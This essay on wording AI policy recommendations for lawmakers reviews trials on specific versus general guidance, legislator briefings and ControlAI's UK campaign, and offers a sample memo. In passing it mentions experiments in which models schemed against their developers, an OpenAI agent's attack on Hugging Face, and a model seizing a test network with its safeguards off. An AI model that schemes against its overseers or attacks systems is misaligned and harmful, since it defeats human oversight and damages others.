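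The health psychologists Michie and Johnston (2004) argued in *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific* that rewriting guidelines to specify what, who, when, where and how is the simplest and most cost-effective way to get people to follow them. They cite a study of ten national guidelines in which general practitioners followed precise recommendations on 67 per cent of occasions and vague ones on 36 per cent.

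*Developing clinical practice guidelines* identifies the doctors as Dutch and repeats the comparison. The comparison was not randomised, because the precise and vague recommendations were about different things. Experts may find it easiest to write precisely about simple tasks with strong evidence behind them, which doctors would be more likely to carry out anyway. This could explain part of the 31-point gap. Michie and Johnston overstated the evidence for their conclusion when they called it "ample", since they also noted that an overview of 41 systematic reviews had found no study that changed only the wording of a guideline.

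When the researchers tried to rewrite British guidance on schizophrenia, they could not tell whether staff should encourage patients to take up day hospital treatment or merely offer it. They also had to work out which health professional each recommendation addressed, and the answer differed slightly for each of the five they rewrote. A writer who turns "strengthen oversight" into a sentence with an actor and a verb will probably find similar undecided questions, and it is better to find them before an official does.

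*Words matter*, a later study by Michie and Lester, randomly gave 84 mental health service users in two inner London boroughs either the original public guidance on schizophrenia or a plain English version that specified the same actions more precisely. According to *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, those who read the new version had a better attitude towards the guidance and stronger intentions to follow it. The new version was both easier to read and more specific, so either change could explain the result. The outcome was also an intention, and the frightened students at Yale did not act on their strong intentions.

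*Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* reports a similar pattern among physical therapists, who were more willing to follow a recommendation that specified what to do, for whom and why than one that specified only what to do. Here too, the longer version added a reason as well as precision.

Precise wording helps less when the evidence is weak. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, concluded that better phrasing alone would not stop doctors from giving too much or too little treatment when experts were unsure whether it worked. It suggested describing the patients most likely to benefit. Someone presenting uncertain evidence about AI can similarly describe the conditions in which the danger appeared, for instance with a model's safeguards off and no security team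 present.

### How far officials resemble students and doctors

Few AI policies are as simple to carry out as getting an injection or ordering a medical test. A student can walk to the health centre, and a doctor can usually order a test without winning a vote, but a minister who wants to introduce the vetting bill needs parliamentary time, the agreement of colleagues and money for inspectors. Opponents will also read the bill and may lobby against it, whereas nobody was trying to dissuade the students from using the map.

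Doctors who read a guideline on back pain already agree that they should help the patient, whereas a legislator who reads a recommendation on AI may reject its aim. Stating an unwelcome aim precisely makes the recommendation easier to refuse. The medical results therefore probably apply best to officials who have already accepted a recommendation and have to carry it out. This is consistent with the UN figures, in which much of the disadvantage of specific recommendations seemed to arise when governments decided whether to accept them.

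Interviews with officials in English local government give some support to this reading. In *Reversing the pipeline?*, which examines how councils use public health guidance, one official complained that "sometimes the recommendations aren't specific enough". This official often found a desired outcome in the guidance but wanted to know which activity would produce it. Another asked for short practical examples and case studies. These officials were putting guidance into practice, much as doctors do, rather than deciding whether to support a contested law. Their complaints don't show that they would have done more with clearer guidance.

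### Emails about AI to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the trial most directly concerned with AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages, which combined three types of content with two ways of framing AI.

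Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background about the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Expert emails gave more neutral facts and included a fact sheet. The frame presented AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics and social effects. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

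Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone followed a link to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective. Offices also responded equally to the ethical and economic frames.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make a small change look large. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the figure would have been 64 for the expert emails and 67 for the stories. If 200 had engaged, the figures would have been 256 and 268.

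The trial measured engagement, which is a weaker outcome than persuasion. A legislator might open the story about Williams out of curiosity, or to prepare an argument against regulating facial recognition. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as just as "persuasive" as expert information, but the trial did not measure what recipients thought about AI policy afterwards or which bills they supported. It also could not compare specific recommendations with general ones, because every email made the same request, to look at some material and come to a webinar.

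Legislatures with more resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures that most need outside information may have the least capacity to take it in. The researchers could not randomly assign resources to legislatures, so other differences between states might explain the pattern.

The results may also be out of date. The trial took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when legislators of both parties were equally receptive to ethical concerns. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff has since used a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies to examine how AI policy, which at first looked bipartisan, becomes partisan. Officials can also now get background information from AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that, in a survey of 2,060 federal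 policymakers and senior staff, 27 per cent said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. An email that offers a basic fact sheet may be less useful to an aide who can get one from a chatbot.

### Briefings on randomly chosen bills

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer measured whether legislators put their names to a bill, a more serious commitment than following a link. He worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus of a US state legislature, a group of members interested in issues that affect former soldiers. He researched 16 bills and offered one-to-one briefings to 76 of the chamber's 99 members. For each legislator, he randomly picked four of the bills as briefing topics, so he could compare how the same person treated bills with and without a briefing.

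The printed reports were short. One covers a bill on scholarships for students in military training (ROTC), whose training courses counted toward a cap on funded credits. It lists the sponsors, explains the current law and the problem, gives the solution in one line ("Exempt ROTC courses from the cap") and puts the cost at more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

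| | Without briefing | With briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one legislator and one bill | 912 | 304 |
| Pairs in which the legislator backed the bill | 74 | 41 |
| Rate | 8.1% | 13.5% |

Of the 304 pairs, 41 led to a signature, roughly two thirds more than the 25 or so expected if the briefings had made no difference. Zelizer's more careful estimate, which allows for differences between bills and between legislators, is an increase of 5.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). The true effect could therefore range from a fifth more signatures to about twice as many.

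One bill had a drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. After the sponsor corrected the text, 78 per cent of legislators who had not heard about the error from Zelizer signed the bill, and 93 per cent voted for it. Both rates were about 16 percentage points lower among those Zelizer had told. Zelizer hadn't planned this comparison and warns against reading much into a single bill. But it suggests that a briefing can leave doubts that remain after the sponsor fixes the problem. A communicator who criticises a draft AI bill should tell the same offices when the sponsor amends it.

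The briefings worked mainly on legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills. At an average level of past support, 10.7 per cent of briefed legislators signed, compared with 5.1 per cent of those not briefed. At low levels of past support, the briefings made little difference. They therefore widened the gap between likely supporters and likely opponents. Zelizer cautions that past support was not randomly assigned and may reflect friendships as well as ideology.

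Two related experiments in the same legislature suggest other ways for information to spread. In one, legislators who had no briefing on a bill but shared an office with someone who did were also more likely to sign. This indirect effect was nearly 80 per cent as large as the effect of a briefing, and appeared only for bills that reached the floor. In the other, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly selected bills. Discussion increased support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's, whereas the private briefings had mostly increased support among legislators who were already sympathetic.

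Because Zelizer chose the bills at random, the trial can show that briefings caused the extra signatures. Campaigners' own records, such as ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, lack a randomized comparison. However, the veterans' bills in the trial were unusually easy to support, and only one of the 16 received any votes against it. The briefings also had little competition, because no veterans' group had a registered lobbyist and the legislature had closed its veterans' committee some years before. A legislator working on frontier AI in 2026 hears from some of the richest companies in the world, so one more briefing may have less effect.

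The trial also compared a briefing with no briefing, so part of the effect could have come from drawing attention to the bill. A vaguer report on the same bill might have done nearly as well or much worse.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hardly any trial has followed officials long enough to see whether they changed a policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) followed the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities after randomly inviting 881 of them to a 45-minute session at a convention in Brasília. The presenter described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, summarised studies showing that the letters work, and handed out a printed brief.

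Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended the session. The researchers asked municipal officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality sent reminder letters. In the control group, 32 per cent said it did. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent the letters by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

The effect of an invitation was smaller, because most invited mayors did not attend. If invitations worked only through attendance, each one raised the probability of sending a letter by about 0.379 × 10 = 3.8 percentage points, or about 33 more municipalities across 881 invitations. An organisation planning similar sessions on AI should use the 3.8-point figure for its budget, since it can't make officials attend.

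The session combined a specific measure with evidence for it. Hjort and colleagues believe the evidence made the difference, and they found lasting changes in what mayors and their tax officials believed about reminder letters. The session also didn't increase the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which suggests it did more than remind mayors to collect taxes. But the researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Testing this would have required a third group of mayors who were told to send reminder letters but heard nothing about the studies.

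In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict the effect of programmes for young children, then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved further when the study was large. Whether the study came from a rich or a poor country made no difference. About a quarter did not change their estimates. For a briefing on AI, this suggests giving the size of a study along with its result, for example "12 out of 12 runs", as in Zero Energy, rather than "every run".

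Reminder letters are a very easy policy to adopt because they are cheap, they bring in money, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without new legislation. The vetting bill has none of these advantages, so the 10-point effect is more relevant to small measures within an official's existing powers, such as adding a question about AI testing to a purchasing form.

### Policy briefs with and without a named expert

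Researchers often send officials a policy brief, a document of a few pages that summarises evidence on one issue. *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) compared three versions of a brief on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. The first contained only the evidence. The second added an opinion piece credited to Lawrence Haddad, an expert who had co-written the underlying review, and the third credited the same piece to an unnamed research fellow. A control group received a brief on a different subject.

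The brief mostly helped people who had no view to form one. It raised the share of readers with an opinion about the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the type of project. Readers who already had a view generally kept it. About half of the participants initially believed that the evidence for two of the projects was strong, which the brief challenged. Those who believed this most strongly rated the brief more favourably than others did but did not change their minds. Similarly, an official who praises a briefing on AI may not agree with it.

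The three versions had similar effects on beliefs. But people who received Haddad's opinion piece were more likely to tell others about the brief's message or pass it on, apparently because they found the brief convincing. The opinion piece gave readers a stronger call to act than the evidence alone, so this trial comes closest of these to comparing a brief with and without a recommendation. However, the piece was still an opinion about research findings, and the trial did not vary how precisely it told readers what to do.

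The effect of the expert's name is uncertain because participants reported their own actions and many dropped out over the three months. The researchers also compared three versions of the brief with the control group on eleven actions at three points in time. Even if the brief had no effect, about five of these 99 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

The researchers emailed more than 75,000 people on the mailing lists of development organisations, and 807 joined. About 60 per cent of the participants worked for aid agencies or charities and another 20 per cent were academics, so they were not typical officials either. The World Economic Forum's *Do policy briefs change beliefs?* (2015) describes them as an extremely select group who were perhaps very interested in the topic or had time to spare.

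The trial also found that many participants did not follow through on their intentions. A week after reading, 60 per cent of those who had intended to tell someone about the message said they had done so. Of the 20 who had intended to commission new research, only four had. An official who promises at a meeting to "look into" licensing is making a promise more like the one to commission research, so the communicator should arrange a date to ask what happened.

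### Experiments on AI in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested messages about technology on the public and on AI experts. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story about their own lives in a future under different policies, with an AI system suggesting details. The stories dealt with satellite cybersecurity and cuts to science funding. Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading an ordinary description did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Views on policy changed by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

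A vivid story can therefore make a danger feel real without doing much to increase support for a policy. Fear had a similar effect on the students. There may have been more room to change people's views on satellite security, but the experiment can't show why the results differed between the two topics.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports on dial tests, in which people register their reactions to a message as they hear it. In one round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the next round, Engagious replaced them with an account of the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and reported a sizeable persuasive effect.

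This does not necessarily contradict Schiff and Schiff, who found that stories and expert information did equally well, because the Engagious script cited the opinions of company leaders, not neutral facts, and the test measured persuasion instead of engagement. The comparison was also not randomised. News of the attack spread between the two rounds, so the later audience might have reacted more strongly even to the old script.

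Researchers could adapt a few designs to study specific wording. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows members of the public pairs of proposals and randomly varies each proposal's purpose, who develops it and whether it applies nationally or internationally. One purpose is to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", and another is to strengthen innovation. Both are general, but researchers could add a feature to each pair, such as a named agency or a deadline, and see whether support rose or fell.

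*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a summary of safety concerns by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The texts differ in author, subject and tone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of these features. It also didn't test policymakers.

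Research on officials and AI has mostly relied on surveys. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 on particular AI policies. Such a survey can show which policies officials favour, but not whether they would have responded differently to a vaguer or more precise version.

### The missing trial

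No known trial has tested whether policymakers respond differently to specific and general AI recommendations. The evidence that specificity encourages action comes from students, doctors and patients. Some records are used to argue that precision puts officials off, but they can't separate how precise a recommendation is from how much it demands.

A trial would be feasible, since Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can email every state legislature. The harder part is to vary the precision and keep the demand the same. These two requests come close:

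> Please press your state's technology agency to be more open about the AI systems it uses.

> Please write to your state's technology agency by 1 March 2027 and ask for a list of the AI systems it has bought since January 2025.

A legislator could satisfy either the general or the specific request by sending one letter. Researchers could ask the agencies how many letters about AI systems had arrived by a fixed date, and count any such letter equally for both groups. This would prevent the general request from appearing more effective merely because more actions seem to fulfil it. They could then repeat the trial with general and specific versions of a more demanding request, such as sponsoring a bill, to see whether precision matters more when officials have more to lose.

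If the 7,300 offices were split evenly and about 5 per cent responded to the general request, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of one and a half percentage points. In the House of Commons, which has 650 members, the difference would have to be about six points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it. Legislators also talk to each other, as Zelizer's results on shared offices show. If the members of the "Frontier AI Legislators" chat compared their emails, the two groups would no longer be separate. It would be safer to send the same version to everyone in a state, though the comparison would then be less precise because there are only 50 states.

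The trial could also separate the effects of evidence and recommendations, a question left open in Brazil. One group of offices would receive evidence alone, another a recommendation alone, and a third both.

The table covers the randomised studies with the most bearing on wording or on informing policymakers.

| Study | Participants | What varied | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
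| Leventhal and colleagues | Students | Level of fear; specific plan or general recommendation | Attitudes, intentions, tetanus injections | Fear changed attitudes and intentions; the plan increased injections |
| Shekelle and colleagues | Doctors | Specific or vague guideline | Tests ordered for patients described on paper | More appropriate and fewer inappropriate tests with the specific guideline |
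| Michie and Lester | 84 mental health service users | Original guidance or a plainer, more specific version | Attitudes and intentions | Both improved |
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | Story, expert information or background; ethical or economic frame | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | Up 34% with stories and 28% with expert information; frames equal |
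| Zelizer | 76 state legislators, 16 bills | Briefing or no briefing on a bill | Signatures in support of the bill | 13.5% with a briefing, 8.1% without |
| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Invitation to a session on reminder letters | Use of the letters 15 to 24 months later | Up 10 points among those who attended, from 32% |
| Beynon and colleagues | 807 volunteers, mostly in aid work or research | Brief alone, or with an opinion piece by a named or unnamed author | Beliefs, intentions and reported actions | Similar effects on beliefs; more sharing with a named expert |

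## Briefing lawmakers in person and on paper

Campaigners already brief lawmakers on AI, though no trial has shown them which wording works best. ControlAI, which helped draft amendment NC12, has described its methods in detail. Its policy adviser, leticiagarcia, held more than 150 meetings with UK lawmakers and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. According to ControlAI, 140 of these were introductory briefings, and the lawmaker attended all but 14 of them in person. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

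### Getting the meeting

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. The adviser first looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to others without an introduction worked better than expected. Many lawmakers found time for a 45-minute briefing. The adviser sent repeated, friendly reminders to those who didn't reply, and some later said they were grateful for the persistence. At the end of each meeting, the adviser tried to ask which colleague might also be interested.

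Emails from the public produced far fewer direct results. lgonza reports that ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures on the group's statement, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. The emails may also have made lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting.

### What lawmakers know

By leticiagarcia's estimate, 80 to 85 per cent of lawmakers in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Some people assumed that if an AI system misbehaved, an engineer must have programmed it to. One lawmaker trusted company boards to stop any product that posed an unacceptable risk.

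Their offices had little capacity to learn more. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of whom worked mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Offices in Washington had similar gaps. ControlAI quotes an American advocate who met at least five congressional offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Another office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. Staff in that position need some background before they can judge whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

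These are one campaign's impressions, mostly from before the events of 2026. Lawmakers have since dealt with the withdrawal of two Anthropic models and the attack on Hugging Face, so briefers should probably start by asking what they already know.

### The order of explanation

leticiagarcia advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a lawmaker would reasonably expect the campaigner to prove it. The adviser instead shows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Some lawmakers suspect that company executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The adviser then points to signatories without that motive, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

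Once the lawmaker is interested, the adviser explains why developers might lose control of an AI system. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from data, and inspecting its internals reveals little about how it works. The adviser sums this up by saying that AI is "grown, not built". Lawmakers need this background to make sense of experiments in which models schemed against their developers. It also helps to compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them.

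Lawmakers have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues, so the adviser avoids jargon and keeps the main points easy to repeat. Printed news articles are useful because lawmakers often ask to keep them. The adviser keeps about four fifths of the talk the same from one meeting to the next and uses the rest to try new arguments. Meetings with staff are the best place to try them, because staff ask more questions and say what they haven't understood.

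In the early briefings, the adviser waited too long to tell lawmakers what they could do. Halfway through one explanation, a lawmaker interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI says the adviser has since raised next steps earlier. A single lawmaker can't redirect the AI industry but can ask a minister a question, speak in a debate or back a public statement.

### The ask

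ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a short statement. The statement cited the experts' warning about extinction and described superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) as a danger to national and global security. It also called on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The request was specific, because anyone could check whether a lawmaker had signed, but the statement's recommendation was general. It didn't define the most powerful systems, choose a regulator or set a date. ControlAI already had its licensing proposal, which included a regulator that could prohibit the development of superintelligence, but left it out of the statement. Lawmakers of every party received the same request. With Labour members, the adviser could add that their own government had made the promise.

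Lawmakers are usually polite, so praise after a meeting is weak evidence that it worked. leticiagarcia looks for actions instead, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament.

### What the results show

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", though several staff and MPs had warned that nobody would. A year later, lgonza reported 125 signatories, 93 in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The share who signed had risen to about 48.5 per cent, counting only lawmakers who weren't already supporters when they were briefed.

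That rate doesn't account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings by then. Even if each was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, 48.5 per cent would be about 78 people. The other 47 or so must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

The rise in the success rate is also hard to interpret. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed and the overall rate reached 48.5 per cent, about 60 per cent of the later ones must have signed. ControlAI attributes its faster growth to its supporters, who began introducing colleagues once they numbered 40 or 50. But some lawmakers from early meetings may have signed later, and the two rates may be defined differently.

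About 59 of the 140 introductory briefings were with MPs or their staff, which is 9 per cent of the House of Commons. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so fewer than half of the remaining 91 per cent are likely to sign.

ControlAI also had no control group. In Zelizer's trial, three in five of the signatures that followed a briefing would probably have come without one, but a campaigner with no comparison group would have credited the briefings with all of them. Few lawmakers would have signed ControlAI's statement unprompted, since lgonza found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had previously signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, but some might have signed after a short email. ControlAI could test this by briefing a random half of the next 80 lawmakers who agree to meet, and sending the others only an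 email for the first three months. A test that small would probably detect a gap of 30 percentage points in signing rates but could easily miss one of 10.

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it to be among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers. The two people behind the comparison belong to an organisation that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclose all of this. Their conclusion depends partly on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. Their figures for MPs alone look different:

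| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | What MPs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | Signed a statement on AI risk |
| Zero Hour | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | Signed a motion on climate law |

By this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. In its favour, it had only about three people working on UK lawmakers, and most of those lawmakers had never considered its subject. The other campaigns dealt with familiar issues, and signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to little.

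Signing may not commit an MP to much more. One reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), an essay by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, commented that they had looked up what five of the MPs who signed were saying about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The essay's writer replied that experts had expected politicians to reject any talk of extinction, and that the signatures proved them wrong. They did, but voting for a law that costs powerful companies money is much harder than signing.

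### General first, specific later

ControlAI deliberately set out to make lawmakers aware of the danger, and aware that their colleagues knew about it too, before pressing for particular measures. Its requests then became more demanding. After NC12, Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The home page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* campaign now calls for a prohibition too.

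Seventy signatures is a good result for such a demanding request, given that ControlAI's mild statement had 93 in the same Parliament four months earlier. The earlier, general statement may have made lawmakers more willing to sign the specific request. But the attack on Hugging Face also became public in between, and it could have persuaded lawmakers who had never met ControlAI. No comparable group of lawmakers heard the specific request first, so it is hard to tell how much the general statement helped.

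The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign, took the opposite route and demanded one thing from its launch in 2005, a binding national climate law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign had far more staff than ControlAI, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem. A general statement is more useful while a subject is still unfamiliar, so it is less useful for a lawmaker who has already signed one or has followed the news about AI in 2026.

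Waiting too long to be specific is risky. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of a French think tank, cites the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by encouraging people to found new AI companies. The think tank's head partly agrees, but also warns that officials who adopt a measure without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient. A briefing can avoid both problems by explaining the danger and then naming one step that follows from it.

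By the autumn, the British government had not decided what step to take. It told reporters that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, questions that the phrase "binding regulation" leaves open.

### Backbenchers and ministers

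Most of ControlAI's briefings were with people who can't make government policy, whereas companies concentrate on the people who do. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held 314 of these industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with that department, more than the 28 held by everyone outside industry combined.

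lgonza puts the department's overall ratio at 8.7 industry meetings to one other, but 314 to 28 would be about 11 to one. Some meetings may have fitted neither category. The comparison with ControlAI isn't like for like in any case, because the group mainly sought out backbenchers, whose meetings don't appear in the official records. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. The imbalance is still large, and Brussels had a similar one. *The current bottleneck* cites a count of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

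*The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by the same think tank head, argues that in France two or three well-chosen officials matter more than the whole parliament. It describes three ways to run a meeting. In the "bazooka", the visitor delivers a prepared message as if it were the only chance. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps, perhaps with a short note or an introduction. After weeks or months of this, the official may start to call with questions, and the visitor becomes a trusted adviser who can raise larger concerns.

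The bazooka approach is less risky with hundreds of MPs than with a handful of officials who all know each other. But the assistant's approach also has a danger, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, because someone who depends on an official's goodwill has a reason not to raise anything unwelcome. This work also happens in private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it does any good.

In Britain, where ministers usually come from Parliament, it makes sense to do both. At ControlAI's pace of about ten meetings a month, briefing all 650 MPs would take more than five years, longer than a Parliament lasts. A group with a specific request would do better to start with the minister who has the power to act on it and the backbenchers most likely to press the minister to do so.

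### A one-page memo

A memo has to work when its writer isn't in the room. Given how few staff most offices have, the request should come first, followed by the reason, the evidence and its limits. This order rests on the experience of people who brief lawmakers and not on a trial. An invented memo to an MP about the vetting proposal might read:

> Please put this written question to the minister responsible for AI by 29 January 2027: "What checks does the government expect developers to make before they give anyone a version of an AI model with relaxed cyber safeguards?" In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a small, hardened test network in all 12 runs. Its cyber safeguards were off, it started with some internal access, and no security team was defending the network. OpenAI voluntarily vets the users of versions with relaxed safeguards and could stop at any time. If the minister replies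 that voluntary checks are enough, you could ask who inspects them.

The memo contains one request, which the MP can carry out without anyone's agreement. It doesn't mention the full bill, the inspectors or the sample of 100 users, which belong in an attachment for anyone who wants them. An MP is more likely to agree to ask a question than to sponsor a bill, but a question achieves much less by itself. Its main value is that the minister has to answer, and the MP and the campaigner can use that answer in their next request.

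The number of requests to make is a matter of judgement. A commenter on leticiagarcia's account had heard from civil servants that a politician should come away with one key point, or at most two. This advice is second-hand, but it suits a reader who has only a few minutes. A group with five requests can send different ones to different offices, depending on each office's powers. It should give every office the same reasons, because lawmakers talk to each other.

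Staff can reuse ready-made text, such as a question or a sentence for a speech. *The invisible side of AI governance* recommends borrowing phrases from documents that governments have already endorsed, which officials can repeat at little political risk. The writer's think tank sends most of its memos privately to a single policymaker. But counting how often officials reuse such phrases is a poor measure of influence, because they mostly repeat language that was already acceptable. The essay attributes this criticism to ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour and takes it seriously.

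### A briefing book

In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short booklet for policymakers, ahead of a larger report with the Future of Life Institute. The booklet opens with three views of AI: as hype, as a path to superintelligence, or as a powerful but normal technology. It then breaks risk down into threat (who might act and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens if they do). The recommendations come at the end.

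Most of the booklet's recommendations are general, such as stronger testing, early-warning indicators, closer attention to the most capable systems, and investment in resilience. The booklet gives no deadlines or budgets, and the only body it singles out to lead any of the work is CAISI, the federal testing centre. The Government Accountability Office teaches its auditors to be specific and to address someone able to act, and the booklet falls short of that. But those auditors usually write about one agency's known failings, whereas the booklet is for readers who may not yet agree on what AI is. Its recommendations were meant to hold up under all three views, which made it harder to be precise.

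The Federation of American Scientists proposes tracking early-warning indicators, including how long AI systems can work on their own, and tying them to decision points. Small additions could make this more specific, such as asking CAISI to publish that figure every three months from July 2027 and to brief the relevant committees within 30 days if it doubles. A reader who thinks AI is mostly hype could accept that too, expecting the briefing never to happen.

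The most reusable part of the booklet is a list of questions for anyone who proposes a policy. Staff can ask what evidence the proposal relies on, what evidence would change the proposer's mind, and whether that evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. A communicator should prepare answers before the meeting.

### Research or advocacy?

Some campaigners believe AI governance has plenty of research and too few people to carry it to lawmakers. *The current bottleneck* cites an estimate of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or 3.6 to one, and suggests the ratio should be one to one or even one to three. It argues that companies and governments aren't applying the safety measures they already know about, so more ideas won't help much. ControlAI puts less weight on the ratio but agrees that advocacy needs more money and people. It cites a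 count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, although many will have worked on subjects other than AI.

ControlAI and the think tank's head would both benefit if donors moved money towards advocacy, as the head acknowledges. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it first looked. The essay reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A commenter used an AI model to search for the idea rather than the word, and found that 108 submissions (7 per cent) raised loss of control or similar concerns. The writer added a correction but maintained that only about ten discussed a threat to human existence.

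Another commenter doubted that the known measures would be enough. The writer answered that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, but incident reports and outside tests would at least show whether present methods are failing. Others object that hasty advocacy could lock in bad rules. How much this risk matters depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. People who put the chance near one half will accept clumsier laws than people who put it near zero.

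The best reply to the case for advocacy may be that advocates depend heavily on research. The one MP whom the sceptical reader found speaking about superintelligence had relied on experiments by Apollo Research, and the head of the French think tank shows policymakers a study of misbehaving models in every presentation. Research can also correct campaigners' instincts. A commenter who works in advocacy described a Social Change Lab trial with about 3,500 people, which found that job losses were the harm people raised first but among the least likely to make them act.

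A ratio of job titles isn't enough to decide what the next recruit should do. Another general paper on AI risk would add little for an office that hasn't read the earlier ones. But an advocate will struggle to answer a lawmaker who asks what to do without a clear account of who should act and under what power. Preparing that answer takes practical research, such as finding out whether a minister already has the power to inspect a developer's vetting records.

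## When experts should recommend, offer options or hold back

Suppose a researcher finds that a minister already has the power to inspect a developer's vetting records. The researcher can report only this, set out several ways to use the power, or urge the minister to inspect the records by a given date. Each approach has serious defenders, who disagree most when the evidence is limited.

### Advocates and honest brokers

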